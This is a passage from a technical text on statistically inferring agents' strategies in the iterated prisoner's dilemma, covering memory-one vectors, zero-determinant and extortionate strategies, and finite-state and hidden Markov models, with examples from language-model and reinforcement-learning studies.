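With a complete memory-one vector, an observer can make much broader forecasts. McAvoy and Nowak (2019) proved in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* that if all four response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the two players' long-run average payoffs fall inside a polygon whatever the partner does, and the observer can find that polygon by trying 11 partner strategies. The result assumes that the agent responds only to the last round.

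The standard check is to fit a memory-two model, which has a separate cooperation probability for each of the 16 two-round histories and so has 12 more parameters than the memory-one model. The observer has to fit both models to the same responses, so they leave out round 2, which has only one round before it. That leaves 180 responses in the example. If one round of memory is enough, the likelihood-ratio statistic should exceed 21.0 in about 5% of data sets.

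This test looks for any dependence on the earlier round, so it can miss a specific one. Suppose the example's 40 visits to CD all came after round 1. In 20 of them, the partner had cooperated in the round before its defection, and the agent cooperated again 11 times. In the other 20, the partner had defected twice in a row, and the agent cooperated only once. This difference contributes 13.4 to the statistic. If the other states contribute little, the total stays below 21.0 and the test detects no dependence. A test for this one difference would have a single extra parameter and a threshold of 3.8, so 13.4 would be strong evidence. The observer has to choose such a test before looking at the data, since one of the many possible splits will often show a large difference by chance.

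The threshold of 21.0 is also only approximate, and it is a poor approximation when some histories are rare. The 20 visits to DD leave about five for each possible outcome of the round before. If the partner followed a known script, the observer can instead simulate many sets of games from the fitted memory-one vector against that script, calculate the statistic for each set, and count how often it exceeds the value from the real games.

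A test can clearly reject the memory-one model in favor of the memory-two model even if the agent never uses the older rounds to choose a move. This can happen if the agent settles into a cooperative or uncooperative style at the start of each game, because older rounds then reveal the style and help predict its next move.

Information criteria are another way to compare models. They add a penalty for each parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC). In the Bayesian criterion (BIC), it is the natural logarithm of the number of responses, which is 5.3 for 200 responses. Lower scores are better.

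| Model of the 200 responses | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperation rate | 1 | −120.4 | 242.9 | 246.2 |
| Reactive | 2 | −96.8 | 197.7 | 204.3 |
| Memory-one | 4 | −93.3 | 194.6 | 207.8 |

Both criteria rule out a single cooperation rate, but the memory-one model scores better on AIC and the reactive model scores better on BIC. With 180 responses, the evidence that the agent takes its own last move into account is suggestive at best. To score better than the memory-one model on the same data, a memory-two model would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 12 for AIC and by more than 31 for BIC.

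An agent that can remember two rounds may still have learned to use only one. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) showed that the best reply to a partner that ignores the round before last also ignores it. An agent that learned this best reply against a memory-one partner would therefore pass a test for memory-one play, even if it could remember more rounds.

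### Drift and the end of the game

Neither model allows the agent's responses to change during a game. For example, GPT-5 changed its behavior in the last round of the ten-round games in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). When told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, it cooperated in the first nine and defected in the last. Against a steady cooperator, its nine responses after the first round all follow CC, and eight are cooperative, so the estimate of p_CC is 0.89. That suggests an agent that defects at random about one time in nine. A memory-two model has the same problem, because the two previous rounds look the same in round 10 as in round 9.

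The observer can check whether the agent plays differently in early and late rounds by fitting a separate vector to each and comparing the result with the pooled fit. The separate fits add four parameters, so the 5% threshold for the likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.5. The same test on the first and second halves of the collected games can detect an agent that changed during data collection.

End effects differ a great deal between models. The other four models in Pal and colleagues' games cooperated even when they knew they were playing the final round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Google's newest models cooperated until their partner could no longer punish them, then always defected.

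This check is still needed when a language model's prompt limits the history it includes. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows the agent only a set number of recent rounds, but it also gives the current round number. An agent shown only the last round cannot use older moves, but it can still behave differently in round 3 than in round 30.

### What the vector means if the agent remembers more

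If an agent remembers more than one round, each estimated cooperation rate is a weighted average over the histories that led to that state. The rate for CD averages the agent's probability of cooperating after each earlier history h followed by CD, weighted by the share of CD visits that came after h. The agent's strategy determines those probabilities, but the weights depend on both the agent and its partner.

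Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its partner cooperates at random with probability c. An agent in CD cooperated last round, so its partner cannot have defected in both of the two rounds before that. The agent will cooperate again if the partner cooperated in the round before last. The observer will therefore measure

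p_CD = c / (1 − (1 − c)²) = 1/(2 − c).

The probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected is 0.91 against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, 0.67 against a coin-flipper and 0.56 against a partner that cooperates 20% of the time. Against a partner that strictly alternates between C and D, it is 1. The agent follows the same fixed rule in all four cases. An observer who had measured 0.67 against the coin-flipper would expect the agent to retaliate after a third of the alternating partner's defections, but it would never retaliate.

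Gradual responses are harder to spot. McAvoy and Nowak study agents that remember their own last cooperation probability and adjust it after each of the partner's moves. Suppose such an agent moves its probability a tenth of the way towards 1 when the partner cooperates and towards 0 when the partner defects. Against a coin-flipper, it cooperates after 55% of the partner's cooperations and 45% of its defections, which looks like a nearly random player with r = 0.1. The reactive formula then predicts 45% cooperation against AllD, but the agent's probability of cooperating, starting from 50%, falls to 6% after 20 defections in a row. The partner's move two rounds back changes that probability by only 9 percentage points, so a memory-two test can easily miss the effect even with 1,000 rounds.

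To test whether one round of memory is enough and the agent is otherwise stable, the observer can estimate one vector from play against a mostly cooperative partner and another from play against a mostly uncooperative one. This again adds four parameters. If both conditions hold, the two vectors should agree within their intervals.

An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros estimated how often language models cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD, when the models saw up to 20 rounds of history. Pal and colleagues make a related criticism of this study, regarding those rates as summaries of behaviour rather than the strategies the models were using.

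### Asking a language model for each response

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem by never showing a model more than the last round. Their prompt describes the game with the payoffs used here, calls the two moves L and R, and does not mention the prisoner's dilemma. It then gives both players' moves in the previous round and requests a single letter. They tested each model 50 times on each of the four possible last rounds, and 50 times on the first move with a slightly different prompt. They used settings, such as a temperature of zero, that make the models' output nearly deterministic. Four of the five models cooperated this many times out of 50.

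| Model | First move | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o played grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only after CD. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to WSLS, although the interval for its response to DD runs from 0.29 to 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B played a generous version of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and WSLS because it cooperated in 27 of 50 trials after DC.

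This design gives every state the same number of visits, even states the model would rarely reach in play. But 50 identical prompts at near-deterministic settings mostly repeat one calculation, and they provide little evidence of how a model responds to other wordings. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger once the prompt stated the probability that the game would end after each round, even at 1%. Adding "Play like a pro" moved Claude from Forgiver to WSLS. When Pal and colleagues told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to AllD, though GPT-5 and Llama were less consistent on the first move.

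The amount of history in the prompt also affected play. Pal and colleagues ran a second version that showed the previous two rounds. Claude, which had always cooperated after CC, defected after CC if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. The other four still cooperated after CC regardless of the earlier round. Claude's vector in the table is therefore accurate when Claude sees one round, but not when it sees two.

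Some of the conclusions also depend on treating 50 cooperations out of 50 as a probability of exactly 1. Pal and colleagues test whether each vector is a "partner" strategy, meaning that it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. All five vectors qualify in an infinitely repeated game, but only the GPT-4o and Llama vectors do when the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. A true cooperation rate of 0.99 after CC would usually produce 49 or 50 cooperations out of 50, but it would not count as full cooperation.

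Actual play provided only a limited check on the vectors. When the models played one another in games of "at least ten rounds", every game was fully cooperative. This agrees with the CC column but does not test the other three columns.

### Vectors learned in training

For reinforcement-learning agents with tabular policies, researchers can read the five probabilities directly instead of estimating them. Foerster and colleagues did this in the work that introduced LOLA. A "naive" learner improves its own payoff as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead chooses its parameters θ₁ to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where V₁ is its expected payoff, θ₂ is the partner's policy and Δθ₂ is the change from the partner's next learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

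*LOQA* (2024), which presents a later method of this kind, explains why shaping tends to produce reciprocity with the structure of tit-for-tat. If the agent defects more often after its partner defects, defection becomes less valuable to the partner, which then learns to defect less. Likewise, cooperating after the partner cooperates makes cooperation more valuable to the partner, which then learns to cooperate more.

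Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents and 50 pairs of naive learners, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They report an 81.0% probability of playing TFT for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of steady cooperation, and naive pairs averaged −1.98, close to the −2 of steady defection.

The naive learners' two numbers are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of the pairs had played TFT from a cooperative start, the average would have been about −1.8. One cooperative pair out of 50 would produce the reported average of −1.98 and standard deviation of 0.14. Perhaps the percentage includes agents that had the responses of TFT but opened with defection, since two such agents defect forever. The percentage alone is a poor guide to how the naive agents played, and the five probabilities would have been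 more useful.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, note that when ordinary action-value learners with one round of memory rarely explore, the only stable outcomes for a pair are AllD, grim trigger and WSLS, not TFT. In their simulations, the share of pairs that reached WSLS rose above 80%. Their agents choose the better-valued move with probability 1 − ε/2, where ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.01, an observer who left exploration on would measure cooperation rates near 0.995 and 0.005 instead of 1 and 0.

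More recent work on opponent shaping often reports other quantities. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) plots the average reward and the share of rounds spent in each state as language-model agents train. To estimate the four responses in the vector, a reader would also need to know how often each state led to each next move.

In the latest successor, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find a learning rule called DUOS. An agent using DUOS follows a memory-one policy for a 20-round match, then DUOS adjusts its cooperation probability for the first move and for each last-round state. The rule's inputs include the partner's cooperation rate in each state during the match, estimated as described above but with smoothing.

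DUOS played 50 matches against a naive learner with the payoffs used here. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The partner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy from match to match, which an observer could not learn from the final policy alone. Pooling all 50 matches would only give an average of many different policies.

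## Testing whether an agent plays a zero-determinant strategy

Some memory-one vectors tie the partner's average payoff to the agent's own, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered these zero-determinant strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Against the best-known kind, the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's even more. An observer can test for such a strategy using either the estimated vector or the payoffs that the agent and many different partners earn.

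### From four responses to a payoff line

Take the agent's four response probabilities and subtract 1 from the two that follow its own cooperation:

(p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD)

Each entry is the expected change in the agent's cooperation from one round to the next. Cooperation goes from 1 to p_CC after CC, where the agent has just cooperated, and from 0 to p_DC after DC, where it has just defected.

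Over a long game these changes average zero. The agent's cooperation starts and ends somewhere between 0 and 1, so the total change over n rounds is at most 1 and the average is at most 1/n. If v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the long-run shares of rounds in each state, then

v_CC(p_CC − 1) + v_CD(p_CD − 1) + v_DC·p_DC + v_DD·p_DD = 0.

The partner's strategy affects the four shares, but the equation holds for every partner.

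The same shares determine the average payoffs. Let a be the agent's payoff per round and b the partner's. Across CC, CD, DC and DD, the agent earns (3, 0, 5, 1) and the partner earns (3, 5, 0, 1). Now suppose there are three numbers α, β and γ such that

- p_CC − 1 = 3α + 3β + γ
- p_CD − 1 = 5β + γ
- p_DC = 5α + γ
- p_DD = α + β + γ.

Multiply each equation by its state's share and add them up. The left side is zero, and the right side is α times the agent's average payoff plus β times the partner's plus γ:

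αa + βb + γ = 0.

This is a straight line determined entirely by the agent's four responses. The partner can only choose where on the line the two players' payoffs fall.

The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's derivation. As Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) explain in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, αa + βb + γ is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. The second column is the agent's modified vector, and the fourth is the combination of payoffs. If these two columns are equal, the determinant is zero.

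There are four equations but only three free numbers, so most vectors do not qualify. With the payoffs used here, eliminating α, β and γ leaves one condition:

3p_CC − 2p_CD − 2p_DC + p_DD = 1.

With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0), a memory-one strategy is zero-determinant if 3p_CC − 2p_CD − 2p_DC + p_DD = 1, where p_XY is the probability that the agent cooperates after it played X and its opponent played Y. Tit-for-tat satisfies this condition (3 − 2 = 1). Grim trigger doesn't, because the left side equals 3, and neither does win-stay lose-shift, which gives 4. Unconditional strategies also fail, because an agent that cooperates with the same probability after every state always gives 0.

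Unconditional agents nevertheless keep the payoffs on a line, because only the partner's overall cooperation rate can vary and both payoffs depend on it linearly. Mamiya and Ichinose proved that zero-determinant and unconditional strategies are the only memory-one strategies that enforce a line, and that the unconditional lines always slope downwards. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, proved the same for games with a continuation probability below 1, and their result also covers partners with longer memories.

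### Extortionate, fair and generous lines

An extortionate strategy enforces a line through the mutual-defection payoffs:

a − 1 = χ(b − 1), with χ > 1.

Setting γ = −(α + β) produces a line on which the agent gains χ points above 1 for every point the partner gains above 1, where χ = −β/α is the extortion factor. The last of the four equations then requires p_DD = 0.

The vector (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), called Extort-2, has α = 1/18 and β = −1/9, so χ = 2. Against AllC, the strategy cooperates in three quarters of rounds and earns 3.5 while its partner earns 2.25, which are 2.5 and 1.25 above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Against AllD, both players earn 1. A partner that adjusts its play to earn more will therefore cooperate more, and Press and Dyson concluded that such a partner does best by accepting the extortion.

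TFT is the case χ = 1. Its modified vector is (0, −1, 1, 0), which is 0.2 times the agent's payoffs minus 0.2 times the partner's, so α = 0.2, β = −0.2 and γ = 0, and the line is a = b. Mamiya and Ichinose show that any vector with p_CC = 1, p_DD = 0 and p_CD + p_DC = 1 also enforces equal payoffs.

A generous strategy enforces a line through the mutual-cooperation payoffs, a − 3 = χ(b − 3), again with χ > 1. If the pair falls short of full cooperation, the agent loses more than its partner. With χ = 2, one such strategy is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Equalizers are strategies with α = 0. For example, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds every partner's average payoff at 2.

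### Fitting the nearest extortionate strategy

An estimated vector will almost never satisfy these equations exactly. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, therefore measure how far it is from doing so. They find the values of α and β that make

(2α + 2β, −α + 4β, 4α − β, 0)

as close as possible to the agent's modified vector, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. The observer then reads off the squared error that remains and the fitted factor −β/α. Suspicion of extortion requires a small error and a factor above 1. The researchers leave the cut-off for the error open.

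Their example is a 20-round game between Extort-2 and a partner that alternates between C and D. Extort-2 cooperated after two of two visits to CC, one of five to CD, three of eight to DC and none of four to DD. The measured vector is (1, 0.2, 0.375, 0), quite far from the true one, and the modified vector is (0, −0.8, 0.375, 0). Minimising the squared differences gives two equations,

21α − 4β = 2.3 and −4α + 21β = −3.575,

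whose solution is α = 0.08 and β = −0.155. The factor is 0.155/0.08 ≈ 1.94. The fitted entries are (−0.15, −0.70, 0.475, 0), which miss the measured ones by 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so the squared error is 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0425.

The fitted factor is close to the true value of 2 partly by luck. With so few visits, the standard error of α is about 0.04, and its true value is only 0.056. Since α is the denominator of the factor, another 20 rounds could easily produce a factor of 1 or 10. The error of 0.0425 is about what a true Extort-2 player would be expected to produce with these visit counts, so an observer cannot require a much smaller error after 20 rounds. One hundred times as many visits would reduce the expected error to about 0.0004.

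For the payoffs used here, the squared error simplifies to

(3p_CC − 2p_CD − 2p_DC − 1)²/17 + p_DD²,

which makes it easy to calculate what the test returns for known strategies.

| Strategy | Squared error | Fitted factor | Line the strategy enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 0 | 2 | slope 2, through (1, 1) |
| TFT | 0 | 1 | slope 1, equal payoffs |
| Semi-Grim | 0.025 | 2.8 | none |
| AllD | 0.059 | −2.9 | slope −4 |
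| Generous (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 0.066 | 0.89 | slope 2, through (3, 3) |
| Grim trigger | 0.235 | 16 | none |
| WSLS | 1.235 | 16 | none |
| AllC | 1.235 | 0.06 | slope −1.5 |

The test needs both the factor and the error. WSLS has a factor of 16 even though two WSLS players cooperate with each other in every round, and only its large error shows that the factor is misleading. AllD has a small error, but its negative factor rules it out. Language models that Pal and colleagues told to exploit the other agent switched to AllD, so this case comes up in practice.

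The fitted factor also doesn't show whether a strategy is generous. The generous strategy in the table loses twice as much as its partner whenever cooperation breaks down, but the fit forces the line through (1, 1) and gives a factor of 0.89. To look for generous strategies, the observer should first check the general condition and, if it roughly holds, fit a line through (3, 3).

Semi-Grim is more worrying because it passes both parts of the test. Breitmoser's vector for average human play has a smaller error than Extort-2 had in the 20-round example, and its factor is well above 1.

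### Checking the payoffs against many partners

A zero-determinant strategy enforces a linear relation between its own payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner plays. An observer can test for this by playing the agent against many partners and checking whether the payoff pairs fall on a line. Mamiya and Ichinose do this in simulation, pairing each fixed strategy with 1,000 random memory-one partners plus AllC and AllD. The points fall on a line for an extortioner, an equalizer, TFT, AllC and AllD, but scatter for WSLS.

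Applied to Extort-2 and Semi-Grim, with long-run averages for four simple partners, the check gives the following.

| Partner | Extort-2 earns | Its partner earns | Semi-Grim earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3.50 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Alternates C and D | 2.54 | 1.77 | 2.61 | 1.59 |
| Coin-flipper | 2.47 | 1.74 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| AllD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.50 |

The payoffs against AllC are identical, and the middle two rows are similar. The strategies differ clearly only against AllD. Semi-Grim cooperates after 10% of mutual defections, so it cooperates with AllD in one round out of eight and earns less than its partner, which an extortionate strategy never does in the long run.

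The least-squares test misses this because that 10% adds only 0.01 to the squared error, but its effect on the payoffs is much larger. An average error of e in the agent's responses moves the agent's payoff off the line by e/α. For Semi-Grim, α is about 0.05, so the payoff deviates by about nineteen times the error. An observer who relies on the squared error should therefore also use the estimated vector to calculate the payoffs against a few partners, including AllD.

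The payoff check needs at least three partners, because two points always lie on some line, and the partners must differ in ways that would expose payoffs off that line. Tit-for-two-tats earns the same as its partner against both AllC (3 each) and AllD (1 each), so with only those two partners it would look like a fair strategy. Against the alternating partner it never retaliates, and earns 1.5 to its partner's 4.

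The test also needs long games. The average change in cooperation is exactly zero only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In a game of n rounds, the remaining change can shift Extort-2's expected payoff by up to 18/n. In a ten-round game that is 1.8 points, which would hide any linear relation between the players' payoffs. Randomness in the agent's own moves adds scatter with a standard deviation of up to 9/√n, or 0.28 points after 1,000 rounds.

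### When the two tests disagree

The tests can disagree when the agent remembers more than one round or adapts to its partner. Measured response rates satisfy the zero-average equation in any long game, however much the agent remembers. If the rates from play against one partner fit an extortionate vector exactly, the two players' payoffs in that game must lie on the extortionate line. But the rates, and with them the line, may be different against another partner. An agent that extorts weak partners and cooperates with strong ones can pass the least-squares test in half its games without enforcing one linear payoff relation across all of them.

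Few visits to a state cause the opposite disagreement. When a state never occurs in a match, Knight and colleagues replace the missing rate with the agent's overall cooperation rate. A TFT agent that meets a cooperative partner stays in CC, so the procedure records it as (1, 1, 1, 1), which is AllC, with a squared error of 1.235. TFT's true error is zero, and its payoffs would lie on the line a = b with every partner.

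This happened often in Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies. TFT's average squared error was 0.773, and its median factor was 0.062, the value for AllC. An observer can avoid the problem by leaving out matches with empty cells, or by flipping some moves so that every state occurs. Knight and colleagues suggest playing in a noisy environment instead of filling in the gaps. Pooling the agent's responses across partners also works if one round of memory is enough to describe the agent.

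In a discounted game, the extortionate line applies to discounted payoffs, which give early rounds more weight. Ichinose and Masuda showed that in these games an extortioner must open with defection, and that extortionate, generous and equalizer strategies exist only if the continuation probability δ is high enough. With the payoffs used here, extortion needs δ above 1/2. By their formula, the smallest factor an extortioner can enforce is 1.83 at δ = 0.8, 1.31 at δ = 0.9 and 1.03 at δ = 0.99.

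To enforce a factor of 2 at δ = 0.9, an agent can open with D and use the Extort-2 responses divided by 0.9, which are (0.988, 0.556, 0.370, 0). The standard least-squares test gives this vector a squared error of only 0.0007 but estimates the factor as 1.22. Multiplying the measured responses by δ before subtracting the 1s recovers the factor of 2. The payoff check must also weight each round's payoff by the probability that the game lasts that long. If the games actually end at random, the observer can get the same result by dividing each player's total payoff over many games by the total number of rounds.

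Misread moves also weaken the link between an agent's responses and its payoffs. Mamiya and Ichinose consider players who sometimes see the wrong move and whose payoffs depend on what they see. Extortionate strategies still exist, but they are weaker. The agent gains more than its partner from any improvement in payoffs, but it can earn less than its partner when payoffs are near the mutual-defection level. TFT generally no longer enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs. A language model that misreads its history could have a similar problem, although its payoffs would normally depend on the actual moves.

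### Trained agents and extortion

Knight and colleagues make the most direct claim that training produced extortion. The highest-scoring strategies in their tournament, which include lookup tables, a neural network and a hidden Markov model, had been trained in earlier work to maximise their score. The researchers conclude that these strategies extort weaker opponents while cooperating with stronger ones.

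Unconditional extortion scored badly in the tournament. Extort-2 beat its partner in 85% of matches but ranked 200th out of 204, with 1.82 points a turn, because 65% of its rounds were mutual defections. The top strategy, a trained lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, won only 23% of its matches but averaged 2.94 points. TFT never won a match and ranked 69th with 2.64. In a simulated population where strategies spread according to their payoffs, the high scorers survived and the extortioners did not.

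The claim that the trained strategies extort selectively is less secure. It rests on squared errors that were high against strong strategies and lower against weak ones, which Knight and colleagues read as a sign of adaptation. But filling in unvisited states produces the same kind of variation in strategies that cannot adapt. TFT's squared error had a variance of 0.301 across partners, almost twice the top strategy's 0.160. Another trained strategy, PSO Gambler Mem1, came fourth and had a variance of 0.333, yet the appendix to a 2019 preprint of the paper by Knight, Harper and colleagues lists its memory as only one round. A fixed memory-one strategy responds the same way to every partner, so most of its variation must come from the states that each partner happened to reach.

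Low errors against weak partners are ambiguous too. The lowest-ranked strategies include AllD and the extortioners, and the top strategies often ended up in mutual defection with them. An agent that has settled into mutual defection has a measured vector close to AllD's, and therefore a squared error near 0.059, even if it extorts no one. The trained strategies outscore some of their partners, so they may well exploit them. Showing extortion would require varying how much a weak partner cooperates, while keeping it recognisable as the same kind of partner, and checking whether the payoffs move along a line through (1, 1) with a slope above 1.

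Agents trained to shape their partner's learning are natural candidates for zero-determinant play, and the same tests help to classify them. Foerster and colleagues most often report TFT, which is fair, as the strategy of LOLA agents. Their payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 also make zero-determinant strategies much easier to find, because the condition becomes p_CC + p_DD = p_CD + p_DC, which every reactive strategy satisfies. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates after 80% of its partner's cooperative moves and never after a defection would be an exact extortioner with a factor of 2. With the payoffs used in the rest of this section, TFT is the only reactive strategy that qualifies as zero-determinant. A claim of learned extortion should therefore always state the payoffs.

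DUOS, Lee and colleagues' learning rule, looks more like an extortioner, but no extortionate strategy in Press and Dyson's sense could produce its payoffs against the naive learner in the long run. Its final cooperation rates imply that DUOS earned about 4.4 a round and its partner about 0.6. An extortionate strategy keeps the two payoffs on a rising line through (1, 1), and they always add up to at least 2, so neither player can fall below 1. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but DUOS exploited the fact that its partner was still learning, which is different from enforcing a payoff line with a fixed policy.

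Of the language models that Pal and colleagues tested in 2026, Llama 3.3 70B came closest to a zero-determinant strategy, and it was on the generous side. Its measured responses of 1, 0.26, 0.98 and 0.56 give 1.08 in the general condition, where an exact match would give 1. The standard error is about 0.15 if the trials were independent. If those responses held up in long games, Llama would earn 3 points a round against AllC, 1.99 against a coin-flipper and 0.57 against AllD, while these partners would earn 3, 2.86 and 2.72 respectively. Compared with full cooperation, a partner that always defected would therefore lower its own score by only 0.28 points a round and Llama's by 2.43.

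## Fitting a finite-state machine to an agent

Some agents' moves depend on events that a memory-one vector cannot capture. Suppose an agent lets its partner defect once in a game and punishes a second defection forever. The partner defects in rounds 50 and 100 and cooperates in every other round. The agent cooperates in round 51 and defects in round 101, although the 50 rounds before each move are identical. Using a longer window of past rounds would not help in general, because the partner could leave a longer gap between its two defections.

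A finite-state machine for this agent has three states: no defections so far, one defection, and punishment. It is a Moore machine, which has a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state based on the current state and the partner's move.

Many familiar strategies can be described without a finite-state machine. If a machine has only one cooperative state and one defecting state, the agent's last move reveals which state it was in, so the last round determines the next move. WSLS, for example, switches state whenever the partner defects, so it cooperates whenever the partner's total number of defections is even. Four responses, one for each possible outcome of the last round, describe this rule completely, even though the count covers the whole game.

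A finite-state machine becomes useful when two states share an action. Tit-for-two-tats needs two cooperative states, one for when the partner has just defected and one for when it hasn't. An agent that punishes each defection for exactly three rounds needs three defecting states and one cooperative state. A table of the last three rounds could also describe this agent, but it would need 64 histories instead of four states.

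Errors can also make a finite-state machine necessary. If an agent following textbook grim trigger cooperates by accident during its punishment, its last move no longer reveals its state. This problem arose in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a 2010 study of people playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, whatever their neighbours had done. The researchers noted that this could come from a noisy version of grim trigger or from players gradually learning to defect. Cooperation rates based only on the previous round could not distinguish the two explanations.

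### Searching for machines in logs

An observer with only logs can list small machines and check which ones reproduce the agent's moves. *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions* (Engle-Warnick and Slonim, 2006) applied this method to people playing a repeated trust game. In each round, the first player either kept their money, leaving both players with 40 cents, or sent it to the second player. The second player could then return some, leaving both with 60 cents, or keep all $1.20, leaving the first player with nothing. After each round, the pair played another with probability 0.8. Later in the session, the same people played games of exactly five rounds.

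The second player has 26 behaviourally different machines with at most two states, and 1,054 with at most three. The same counts apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player also has two actions and sees one of two moves by the partner. Engle-Warnick and Slonim mostly kept to two states but added some larger machines by hand, including fixed-length punishments and rules that stop cooperating after a set number of rounds. This gave 18 candidates for the first player and 32 for the second.

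A machine fits a game if it would have made every move the person made. A set of machines fits a game if any machine in the set does. Adding a machine to a set never reduces the number of games the set fits, so the researchers applied a penalty for each additional machine equal to 5% of the games, regardless of how many states the machine had. With 280 games in the first sample, each machine had to account for at least 14 additional games.

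For the first player in the open-ended games, grim trigger alone fitted 202 games. The best pair of machines fitted only nine more, so the procedure kept grim trigger by itself. For the second player, the best sets of one, two, three and four machines fitted 161, 192, 212 and 224 games. The fourth machine added only 12, so the procedure kept three. The most common of these returned money until the first player failed to send any, punished for one round and then went back to returning it.

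The researchers then checked each chosen set of machines on games played by different people. Grim trigger fitted 67% of those games, close to its 72% in the first sample. The check made more difference for the second player in the five-round games, where the first sample had supported six machines. The researchers tested smaller sets until every machine met the 5% threshold in the new games, which left three.

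Grim trigger's 72% fit overstates the evidence for punishment, because a machine that always sends money also fitted 170 of the 280 games. No pair of machines together fitted more than 211 games, so at least 161 of the 202 games that fit grim trigger also fit unconditional sending. At most 41 games therefore support grim trigger over unconditional sending, and in these the first player stopped sending after the partner had kept the money.

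Transitions are also hard to infer when the histories that reveal them are rare. One of the second player's inferred machines began by keeping the money, which happened in about 11% of games. A first player using grim trigger would then stop sending, so the researchers estimated that they could observe what such a second player did next in only about 3% of games. The machines they inferred for this behaviour differed between the first ten games, the last ten and all twenty. An observer should treat transitions supported by so few games as guesses, even if the machine as a whole fits well.

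If a frozen agent never randomises, one machine has to fit all its games, so the observer can look for the smallest machine that does. This search is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but checking every machine with two or three states is easy. An automatic search also avoids some human habits. In Cusson and Engle-Warnick's experiment, when people drew machines that didn't fit a record, the drawings tended to be more complicated than necessary and to include forgiveness.

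Exact matching works poorly if the agent makes errors. An agent that errs in 5% of rounds would match its own machine throughout only 60% of ten-round games and fewer than 1% of 100-round games. The observer could count mismatches instead, but errors make different machines harder to distinguish. Engle-Warnick and Slonim tried to estimate machines with errors and found in simulations that games averaging five rounds contained too little information to recover the true strategies.

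### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model allows for randomness by giving each state a probability of producing each action and a probability of moving to each other state. The observer has to infer the states from the actions.

A finite-state machine can represent a strategy that responds to its partner only if the probabilities of moving between states depend on what the partner does. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) trained strategies in which the previous round affects both the next action and the next state. *(Re)building Cooperation* fitted a similar model to people in a trust game, letting the amount they received affect their chance of changing state.

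Let b(s) be the observer's probability that the agent is in state s. If the agent then plays a and the partner plays y, the probability that the agent will next be in state s′ is proportional to

Σ b(s) · P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, y),

where the sum covers every possible current state s. For example, suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.95 in a "friendly" state and 0.05 in a "retaliating" state, and a partner's defection moves it from the first to the second half the time. After one defection, the observer considers the two states equally likely. If the agent then cooperates, the probability that it was in the friendly state rises to 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that make all the observed moves most likely. A two-state model of this kind has seven free parameters and a three-state model has 17, so the data requirements grow quickly.

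Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments*, used a different kind of hidden Markov model on much longer games. In their experiment, 92 people played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 96 people changed partners every round. The payoffs for CC, CD, DC and DD were 3, 0, 4 and 1, so the temptation to defect was slightly smaller than in the game used here. The researchers first grouped players by how often they experienced each outcome, then by how often they cooperated after each. They fitted a separate model to each of the resulting subgroups, eight with fixed partners and 11 with changing partners.

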